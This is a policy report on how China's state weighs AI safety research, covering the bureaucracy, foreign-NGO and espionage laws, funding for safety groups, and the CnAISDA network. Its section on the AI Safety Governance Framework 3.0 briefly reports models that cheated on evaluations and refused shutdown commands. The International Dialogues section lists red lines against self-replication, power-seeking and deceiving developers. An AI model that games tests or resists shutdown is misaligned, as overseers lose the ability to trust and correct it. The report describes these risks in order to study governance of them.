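# How the Chinese government weighs AI safety research: national security, foreign influence and competitiveness

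## What "AI safety" means in Chinese policy and who decides on it

China's leaders say that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay under human control, and Chinese state bodies support some AI safety research, meaning work on finding, measuring and preventing serious harm from AI systems. Some of this work concerns frontier risks, the severe dangers of the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape from human control. No published Chinese rule is known to target AI safety research specifically, but the conditions that the state sets on researchers' funding, travel, publications and foreign contacts reflect official caution.

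Those conditions reflect three considerations. National security covers whether research protects the state from dangerous systems, and whether it exposes secrets, data or weaknesses that an adversary could use. Foreign influence covers whether the work has foreign funding or partners, or draws on foreign arguments that officials suspect serve to hold back China's development. Competitiveness covers whether the work helps Chinese AI companies or slows them down against American ones.

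All of these most directly affect openness-oriented work, meaning research that depends on sharing: published test results, model weights (a model's trained parameters) that anyone can download, outside testing, and joint projects with foreigners. If a laboratory publishes a test in which a Chinese model helps hackers, the developer can fix the fault, but foreign intelligence services and the developer's competitors also learn where it is.

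Officials in Beijing deliberate in private, so outsiders have to rely on what becomes public. Published texts, such as speeches, party decisions and standards, contain the leadership's chosen wording but seldom its reasons. Visible decisions, such as a new rule, are firmer evidence of what happened but do not show the motive. Press reports citing unnamed sources sometimes give a motive, but readers usually cannot check them.

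Official statements alone can give a misleading picture of Chinese views on AI safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. China's foreign ministry and state media responded so harshly that some observers thought China had rejected safety cooperation outright. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found more scepticism than rejection in the wider technical and policy community, and growing concern about frontier risks among some of its influential members. The evidence of growing concern comes from private conversations with unnamed people, so it is hard to verify.

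### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for safety (preventing accidents and harm) and security (protection against enemies). The word occurs twice, once in each sense, in a sentence from the Communist Party of China (CPC) Central Committee's *中共中央關於進一步全面深化改革* (2024). This is the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years at which the party sets economic and social policy. The sentence reads 加強網絡安全體制建設，建立人工智能安全監管制度. The official English version translates the first *anquan* as "cybersecurity" and the second as "the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translates the second phrase as "AI security supervision system". Both translations are acceptable. The surrounding paragraph also uses *anquan* for food and drug safety and for public security,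 and the official version translates biological *anquan* as "biosafety and biosecurity".

Because of this ambiguity, a company in China could do a good deal of officially required "AI safety" work without doing anything that a researcher in London or San Francisco would call AI safety. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, from 2021 and 2022, required companies to complete *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms. Sheehan (2024) pointed out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that those evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' rights. Extreme risks were still marginal in Chinese policy debate.

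The official meaning has since expanded to include frontier risks while keeping the older ones. The current catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, the framework includes analysis of models that cheated on evaluations and refused shutdown commands. It also lists information that threatens the state's ideology and supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls, so American chip restrictions count as an AI *anquan* risk under this definition.

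### Security and development as a pair

This breadth follows from Xi Jinping's holistic national security concept, the doctrine that security covers politics, the economy, technology, culture and data as well as defence. In its 2024 decision, the CPC Central Committee promised to "fully apply a holistic approach to national security" and to ensure that "high-quality development and greater security reinforce each other". The second phrase is the standard formula for pairing development with security. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that Beijing puts equal emphasis on AI development and AI security, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

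Equal emphasis gives officials little guidance when the goals conflict. Chinese scholars and policy advisers often quote an older party phrase, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." By that reasoning, a safety measure that delays Chinese models itself endangers the country.

Advocates of safety research can draw the opposite conclusion from the same doctrine. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a February 2025 essay that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. Lu also proposed a body to coordinate safety work between government, industry and laboratories, with the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model. The essay appeared in a journal that the party's official newspaper manages, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the organisation Concordia AI. How the doctrine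 affects safety research therefore depends largely on which part of the state is applying it.

### Who decides, and what each body wants

The party leadership makes the final decisions. The main bodies involved are the Politburo (the party's 24 top officials), the larger Central Committee, and the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. Below them, several agencies compete for authority over AI.

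The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data and public AI services, does most of the regulating. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called it the clear bureaucratic leader in AI governance. Information control was a central goal of its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The CAC took up loss of control over AI systems later. According to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the first explicit loss-of-control scenario appeared in September 2024, in a framework prepared under the CAC's guidance. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with much more autonomy than a chatbot. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and require developers to improve their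 ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, handles the technical detail, turning broad rules into documents that companies can follow. It also publishes the safety governance frameworks, releasing version 1.0 in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, TC260 organised research institutes, companies and a CAC technical centre to draft version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. Chinese safety researchers can probably influence this part of the system most easily, because drafting needs their expertise.

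The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, considers AI in terms of what adversaries might do. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in April 2025 that advanced nations were maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up, as AI Safety in China reported, and called for stronger risk assessment. Chen's longer essay of September 2026 treated AI risk mainly as a matter of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The ministry did not sign any of the AI governance documents that Sheehan tabulated up to 2023. Any influence it has would come through secrecy, travel and foreign contacts.

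The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) wants Chinese science to advance, and it coordinated the national AI plan of 2017. It was also involved early in frontier safety. In September 2021 its expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. One of its vice-ministers, Wu Zhaohui, represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where China signed a declaration on frontier risks. Since about 2020, MOST has had less influence over regulation than the CAC.

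There is less evidence about the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It has co-signed major CAC rules, and in April 2025 a standards institute under it published a report on language models with the technology company Alibaba. The safety practices in that report mostly concern compliance with Chinese rules, and AI Safety in China found no discussion of catastrophic risks in it. That would fit a ministry whose job is to build up industry, but a single co-written report is weak evidence.

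Economic planners gained influence over AI policy in 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) signed that year's generative AI rules second, after the CAC. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains that signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, with consequences for budgets and careers. The NDRC wants to keep regulation from hurting growth.

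The foreign ministry wants China to help write the international rules. According to PTI, Guo said in September 2026 that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role. Technical safety has not been the ministry's strength. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI, the United States sent some of its best technical people to discuss safety. The Chinese delegation was made up more of diplomats with other priorities, and by Singer and Sheehan's account the talks stalled.

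### How the subject reached the top

Chinese scientists raised frontier risks before politicians did. In 2021 Gao Wen, director of a major AI laboratory, warned in a co-authored paper that a self-improving AI would end in catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. Gao also had political standing, having led a Politburo study session on AI. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, spoke about the danger more often and more urgently from 2023. Sheehan argues that such scientists have more influence in China than in the United States, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and Chinese executives are less willing or able to shape public debate.

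The leadership's first statements on AI safety used the language of state security. On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission. According to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), the official summary called for efforts to safeguard political security and to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". It also called for officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", but that phrase referred to national security in general, and none of the quoted wording refers to AI systems escaping control. Five months later Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of principles for other countries to join, which did demand that AI always remain under human control.

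The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 went further, promising to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in the part on national security, under public security governance, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity. A separate part covers content produced by generative AI. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. The argument is good, but the party's follow-up material only partly supports it. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations but did not explicitly refer to frontier risks. An article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, did call for research into "frontier safety technology".

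On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities" and also "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had not used about AI before. The official summary called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". AI Safety in China rates this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document up to then. In the same speech, Xi called for a competitive edge in AI and self-reliance in advanced chips. The summary did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public.

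The slogan at the end of that passage is weaker evidence of a change than the mechanisms the passage names. AI Safety in China took Chen Yixin's use of the slogan in April 2025 as a hint that the minister worried about losing control of AI. But party leaders had used much the same words for years, and in Sheehan's reading the context then was national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

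### A cycle of control and growth

Leadership texts give the direction of policy, but how hard regulators press AI companies has varied a good deal. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they see the country as technologically weak, then tighten control when they see it as strong. The economy also matters in their view, since a booming economy can absorb the cost of a crackdown better than a weak one. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

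| Period | China's view of its own technology | Economy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation, MOST in the lead |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Rebound to 8.4 per cent growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, CAC dominant |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT and American chip controls | 3.1 per cent growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules, NDRC gains influence |
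| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled |

The 2023 generative AI rules are the best single case. In April, the CAC published a draft that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no chatbot could meet. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, included many of the scholars' suggestions. Two years earlier, when the economy was growing fast, the government had fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

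The pattern rests on only four periods, and the motives are inferred largely from timing. The first period also fits imperfectly because growth was steady while regulation stayed light, so technological self-image seems to explain more than the economy does. The cycle describes pressure on companies, which before 2025 was mostly about content and market power. It doesn't track concern about frontier risks, since the National Security Commission meeting and the Third Plenum decision both fall in the third period, when regulators were easing off.

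### DeepSeek-R1 and the balance in late 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company with ties to a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones. The release appears to have surprised China's leadership, which invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings. Local governments and state companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models, but venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan argue that technological confidence and economic growth were moving in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which made Beijing's next steps harder to predict.

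R1 also changed how the state treated the people who build such models. Singer and Sheehan cite press reports that authorities in Zhejiang province were screening DeepSeek's would-be investors and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. Beijing has published no reasons for these measures. If the reports are right, the state now guards the foreign contacts of the engineers who best understand a frontier model's dangers, which matters a great deal for safety research. Singer and Sheehan also expect companies that once set their own frontier safety policies to become warier of departing from what the party seems to want.

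By late 2026 the leadership was pursuing both AI development and safety, with development still the priority. Guidelines that the party and the cabinet issued on 9 October call for breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power and the spread of AI through traditional industry. They also call for monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). The safety clause is nearly the same as the Politburo's from eighteen months earlier. Policy below the leadership level has changed more, with the agent guidelines in May and Framework 3.0 in September. Xi repeated the line about human control in a July speech.

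This fits the cycle theory somewhat poorly. Qian noted in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* in December 2026 that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. Under the theory, a leadership that felt behind should be loosening its controls. It may not feel behind, or it may consider rules on agents a light enough burden to add anyway, and outsiders have no good way to tell. The government has not yet passed a general AI law, which would be more burdensome. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, Reuters reported.

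## Foreign money and foreign contacts: the Overseas NGO Law and AI safety research

China has no general AI law, but older security laws already determine how foreign organisations can pay for AI research there. The main one is the Overseas NGO Law, which has governed foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) since 1 January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was its main drafter, and legislators passed it by 147 votes to one, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities*.

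The law does not mention AI, so a foundation interested in AI safety goes through the same police procedure as one that funds human rights work. The law belongs to a group of security laws from 2014 to 2016 that includes the Counter-terrorism Law. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*, a guide from an online magazine about China, concludes from party and cabinet discussions that Beijing treats foreign NGOs as a security issue first and a civil society issue second.

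### What a foreign foundation has to do

The law, which ChinaFile publishes in full in Chinese and English, covers foreign foundations, social groups, think tanks and other non-profit organisations. Under Article 9, a foreign NGO that has neither registered an office nor filed a temporary activity may not operate in China, or commission or finance any organisation or individual to carry out activities there, openly or in disguise. A foreign foundation's grant to a single researcher can therefore break the law even if nobody from the foundation visits China. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016) gave foreign groups a similar warning before the law took effect.

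A foundation can comply by opening a representative office or by filing a temporary activity with a Chinese partner.

| | Representative office | Temporary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese body needed | A sponsor from an official list, which must approve the office | A state body, people's organisation, public institution or social organisation as partner |
| Condition for the NGO | At least two years of real activity abroad | Legal existence abroad and a written agreement with the partner |
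| Police procedure | NGO applies within 30 days of the sponsor's approval; police decide within 60 days | Partner obtains official approvals, then files at least 15 days before the start |
| Money | Goes through the office's registered bank account | Goes through the partner's bank account, with separate books |
| Later duties | Yearly plan, audited report and inspection | Report within 30 days of finishing; new filing after one year |

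The sponsor comments on the office's annual report, supervises its activities and helps the police investigate breaches. The law does not require any institution to become a sponsor, and a ministry or academy has little to gain by vouching for a foreign foundation with an unfamiliar cause.

The temporary route suits a single research grant better, but its one-year limit makes long projects awkward. The Chinese text applies that limit to every temporary activity, although ChinaFile's English translation applies it only to emergency relief.

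A foreign NGO on either route may not fund profit-making or political activities in China, raise donations there, or do anything that endangers national security or harms national interests. The law defines neither "political activities" nor "national interests", so the police have a lot of room to interpret both.

The police can confiscate unfiled funding and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. A Chinese researcher who knowingly accepts such funding faces the same penalties. If a foreign NGO illegally obtains state secrets or spreads information that harms national interests, the police can detain those responsible for up to 15 days, even if the conduct is not a crime. They can also ban the organisation from the country.

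Article 53 partly exempts foreign universities, academic organisations, and institutes for natural science and engineering. When they cooperate with Chinese counterparts, other state rules apply, but they remain bound by the law's prohibitions on political activity and harm to national security. The law doesn't apply to foreign companies because it covers only non-profits. Microsoft, for example, can fund AI safety research at its Beijing laboratory without going through the police, which a foreign charity funding the same work would have to do.

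### Sharing documents and data since 2023

The Overseas NGO Law mostly governs money and activities, so the Counter-Espionage Law matters more once researchers exchange files. A revision in force since 1 July 2023 extended the definition of espionage to cover documents, data and other materials "concerning national security and interests". *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, pointed out that the revision left key terms undefined and gave the security authorities more discretion to investigate and obtain data.

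The revised law targets acts such as stealing, buying or illegally providing protected material, so not every exchange with a foreigner counts as espionage. But a researcher may not know before sharing an unpublished test result whether it is protected, and the official who decides later may work for the MSS.

The MSS's clearest recent warning to scholars concerned biology. In January 2026, the ministry said that foreign groups were using academic cooperation and public-interest projects to obtain biological samples and genetic data, according to Anews' *China warns of foreign misuse of research ties to obtain biological samples* (2026). It said that some of these groups had lured Chinese institutions with funding or equipment. It also warned that foreign software and cloud platforms might contain hidden ways to extract data. The ministry acknowledged that international cooperation helps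 science, and it did not mention AI safety. But a foreign-funded project that runs Chinese models on a foreign cloud service would have several of the features the ministry warned about.

### An example: paying a university to test models

Suppose a British charity offers a two-year grant to a computer science group at a Chinese public university. The group will test Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publish the results.

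The charity has no office in China, so it needs to use the temporary route, and a public university qualifies as its partner. The university obtains the approvals that state rules require, then gives the local police proof of the charity's legal status, the written agreement, the project's purpose and length, and evidence of where the money comes from. The grant goes into the university's account. The university has to file again after a year, so neither side can count on the second year when they sign the agreement.

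The police can stop the project if they think it breaches the law's general prohibitions. Model testing seems to fall under science, one of the fields the law lists as open to foreign NGOs. Policy advice is riskier because an official could call the grant political funding if the group's paper urged the government to delay a model's release. Officials could also treat a poor safety score for a Chinese model as harm to national interests if they thought it helped American competitors. The law's wording does not require either reading or rule it out.

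If a foreign university replaced the charity, the project would fall under Article 53 and would not need to be registered or filed under this law. The position is less clear if the charity pays a foreign university that then passes the money on, because the law forbids disguised funding but does not explain when using an intermediary counts as disguise. A foreign non-profit that does technical AI research might argue that it counts as an engineering research institute, but a policy think tank could hardly do so.

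The charity may also want the raw results to check the work, including the prompts that led a model to give weapons advice and the logs of any successful attack. Sending these abroad carries more risk under the Counter-Espionage Law than publishing an overall score, because the details could be useful to an adversary. Under rules in force since 20 August 2026, organisations that process what the state classes as "important data" must assess their data security every year, and regulators share the reports with the state security authorities, according to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026). It is unclear whether a set of dangerous prompts would count as important data.

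Publishing results is harder if a model finds flaws in real software, because Chinese rules dictate how researchers and companies disclose them. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had kept a public list of vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, which it said contained only flaws that were already public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the list later disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. The university group might therefore be able to publish how often each model succeeded but not what it broke into.

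### How safety groups support themselves

Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, is one of the few Chinese organisations devoted to AI safety. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference profile of its founder, describes it as a "Beijing-based social enterprise". Chinese national law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, so the label does not show whether Concordia AI is registered as a company or a non-profit, or who funds it. A company can earn money by selling services, but the Overseas NGO Law does not list companies among the bodies that can act as the Chinese partner for a temporary activity. Registering as a company would also not make foreign charity money easy to accept, since the law's ban on unfiled funding covers "any organization or individual".

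Concordia AI has also worked closely with the state sector. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, along with an analysis of risk tests. It is open about its foreign contacts. Tse is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

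Other groups earn their income from regulation. Companies must get onto an official list before launching a public AI product in China, and the list had more than 6,000 entries by early 2026. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that charge for help with the filing and larger firms that sell safety testing. This income is steady, but clients mainly pay for what regulators demand, much of which concerns content. Fewer clients would pay for a study of whether models might deceive their developers.

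Independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026). The article cites Shawn Shieh, a researcher on Chinese civil society, who found that in the years after the Overseas NGO Law, many Chinese non-profits went from receiving 80–90 per cent of their funding from abroad to receiving 80–90 per cent from domestic sources. These figures describe non-profits in general, and the law may not explain the whole change. China's 2016 Charity Law also gave domestic giving a clearer legal basis, so domestic money may have grown while foreign money shrank.

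Little of that domestic money reaches AI safety. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, and more than 60 per cent went to health and education. The Charity Law places charity work under the party's leadership, and ChinaTalk argues that this steers donors towards causes the state has already approved. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety.

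Revised regulations will also tighten requirements on domestic foundations' fundraising and grant-making from 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised regulations on management of foundations* (2026). The regulations include a commitment to "steadily advance direct registration", which could make it easier to set up a foundation. Their effect on an unusual cause such as AI safety will depend on how officials apply them.

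ChinaTalk argues that Beijing would be unlikely to let foreign donors fund Chinese organisations on a large scale, even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks. It also says that Chinese graduates who worry about AI risk have no established career path outside underfunded doctoral programmes and a handful of jobs, and are expected to find a "real" job eventually.

### State money and research output

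Academics were also short of funding in January 2024. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reported, citing Concordia AI, that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studied how AI models reach their decisions, estimated that he spent less than 30 per cent of his working time on safety, partly because he could not find enough funding.

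State-backed institutions have since taken a larger role in AI safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory now has a dedicated safety programme and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026. According to ChinaTalk, the lab produced about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. The other large institutions are a think tank under the industry ministry, the standards committee TC260 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety, started without its own budget or staff.

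None of the large institutions works mainly on safety, so their safety spending is hard to separate from the rest of their budgets. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI also build models. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development. But BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, according to Logogram's analysis of three leading researchers' views, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

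The number of papers has grown despite the funding problem. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the seven months before. The count covered work on large models and on AI for science with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, but left out many safety papers on smaller models. Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, mostly at universities. In October 2026, ChinaTalk described technical safety research as still growing.

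These counts measure activity better than influence or quality, but they suggest that the restrictions on foreign money have done less damage to university research than to independent organisations. A professor with a salary and students can write safety papers without a dedicated grant, as Fu did, while a small non-profit needs funding to pay its staff.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

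Chinese and foreign scientists have continued to meet under the same laws. A foreign non-profit that organises a conference in China also needs an office or a Chinese partner, because the conference counts as an activity there.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of unofficial meetings that began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University have also taken part.

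The first statement called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceiving its makers. A statement from Venice that September called for international agreements on AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to set red lines that others could verify and asked developers to demonstrate safety before deployment.

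The main evidence of how officials received these statements is what they allowed. Two of the four meetings took place in China, and BAAI hosted the one in Beijing. The idea of red lines already had some official standing by then, because Premier Li Qiang had spoken of them at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing statement, according to Concordia AI's report. The scientists were adding detail to language he had already used, which made their proposals safer to discuss. Because he spoke before the Beijing meeting, his remarks are poor evidence that it influenced policy.

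Public contact of this kind continued in 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appeared on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published takeaways from a safety forum in Shanghai with Bengio, Xue and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese officials evidently tolerate these contacts, at least for senior figures. Junior researchers may have less protection.

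### The case for the controls and the cost to research

Beijing publicly defends the Overseas NGO Law by arguing that many countries regulate foreign organisations. *An Interpretation of China's Overseas NGO Management Law*, in the state magazine Beijing Review, makes this argument and attributes much of the criticism to misunderstanding. The comparison does not show that other countries' rules are as strict, but the worry about research funding is real and other governments share it. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that a Chinese institute with close ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had funded research on AI, cybersecurity and covert communications to improve the ministry's spying. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed, many probably in good faith, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics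 to spy on AI*. If MI5 is right, the MSS knows from experience that research grants can be useful to an intelligence service.

Some safety work produces information that a security service would want, such as a test that shows how to make a model attack a power grid. The security argument is much weaker for research on how models represent concepts or why they deceive, which scientists around the world publish openly. The Overseas NGO Law applies based on who funds the research, not what it studies, so a harmless theoretical project funded by a foreign charity requires a police filing while a foreign company's cyber research does not.

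Researchers and their supporters stress the losses to research. ChinaTalk argues that small non-profits in the West let young people spend years on ideas that neither the government nor a leading AI company yet takes seriously. A system built around state institutions is more hierarchical and tends to fund problems that officials already recognise. Some Chinese scholars also object to treating too much science as a security matter, though usually with American restrictions in mind. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating scientific exchange or the movement of talent as security threats. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) includes her essay and one by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who proposed technical exchanges between the two countries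 on safety testing.

The controls make the most sense for raw results from tests of dangerous AI abilities, and the least for general research grants. A narrower law could protect those results without blocking the grants, but Beijing has not proposed one for AI safety.

No public case is known in which Chinese authorities treated AI safety work as foreign interference, and several visible cases suggest the opposite. Huang and Zeng both signed the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Huang has remained prominent at BAAI, and Zeng joined the leadership of CnAISDA. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Concordia AI publishes risk scores for 47 frontier models in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty", even though Chinese models generally rank behind those of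 OpenAI and Anthropic on safety.

The absence of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because China often handles national security cases in secret and the funding rules can stop a project long before anyone is accused of wrongdoing. A university that doesn't want to deal with the police over a foreign grant can turn the money down, and outsiders will probably never hear of it.

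## CnAISDA: an AI safety institute without a regulator's powers

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that work on reducing AI risks. The British and American institutes test advanced models themselves, but CnAISDA has no testing programme of its own and no authority over Chinese AI companies.

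*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of CnAISDA's origins. It draws on hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents, and on dozens of interviews that readers cannot check.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, which a Chinese vice-minister attended. Some of China's leading AI experts soon wanted a Chinese counterpart, because it would give them a formal channel to the new institutes.

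The idea came up publicly in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. A month later, the Third Plenum promised an oversight system for AI safety. According to AI Frontiers, many observers took this as a hint that China would set up a state body to test frontier models.

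Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. In September 2024, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used, but there was no official announcement for another five months.

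Foreign institutes meanwhile had to work out whom to talk to. In October 2024 Elmgren and Guest, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommended five candidates:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, for testing;
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, for technical research and testing;
- TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, for standards;
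- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, for international cooperation;
- BAAI, also for international cooperation.

Peng Cheng Lab was considered less suitable because of its close military links, even though its director, Gao Wen, had warned about self-improving AI in 2021. Four of the five candidates joined CnAISDA, either directly or through Tsinghua. The exception was TC260, which writes the documents that Chinese companies follow in practice.

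CnAISDA's website appeared in early February 2025, only in English and with many broken links, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). CnAISDA launched on 11 February at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, the dean of the Tsinghua institute, chaired the event. He presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and as a way to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The idea of an AI safety institute came from Britain and the United States, so linking CnAISDA to Xi's initiative probably made it easier for Chinese officials to accept.

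Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi's special representative, so the government could easily have endorsed CnAISDA there. The founders claimed to have government support, but no official had publicly confirmed it when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out that spring.

### Eight members and no new agency

| Kind of institution | Founding members | What they bring |
|---|---|---|
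| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Tsinghua provides CnAISDA's address, its telephone number and many of its experts |
| State-backed laboratories | BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both build and test large models |
| Government-affiliated think tanks | CAICT, China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | CAICT tests models and leads an industry alliance; CCID supports industrial development |

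The state supervises all eight members, and none of them is an AI company or an independent non-profit. The new Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes are not listed as members either, although Zeng, who runs the Beijing one, is listed as a CnAISDA expert through his post at the Institute of Automation.

Singer and colleagues argue that a network suited the Chinese Communist Party because the party did not have to choose between competing institutions and could decide later who should do what. The approach also had precedents in Canada, which had already spread the work across existing organisations, and in France and India, which announced similar arrangements in January 2025.

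Paul Triolo also thinks the design was deliberate, since Beijing often governs strategic technologies such as semiconductors through overlapping institutions (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). But Beijing has not published its reasons. The network could also have arisen because the rivals could not agree on a leader, and the months of delay in late 2024 fit that explanation equally well.

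CCID is the odd member, since it had been a minor player in international AI policy and much of its work is supporting industry bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also has a military-industry arm. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to argue for AI development among members more concerned with safety.

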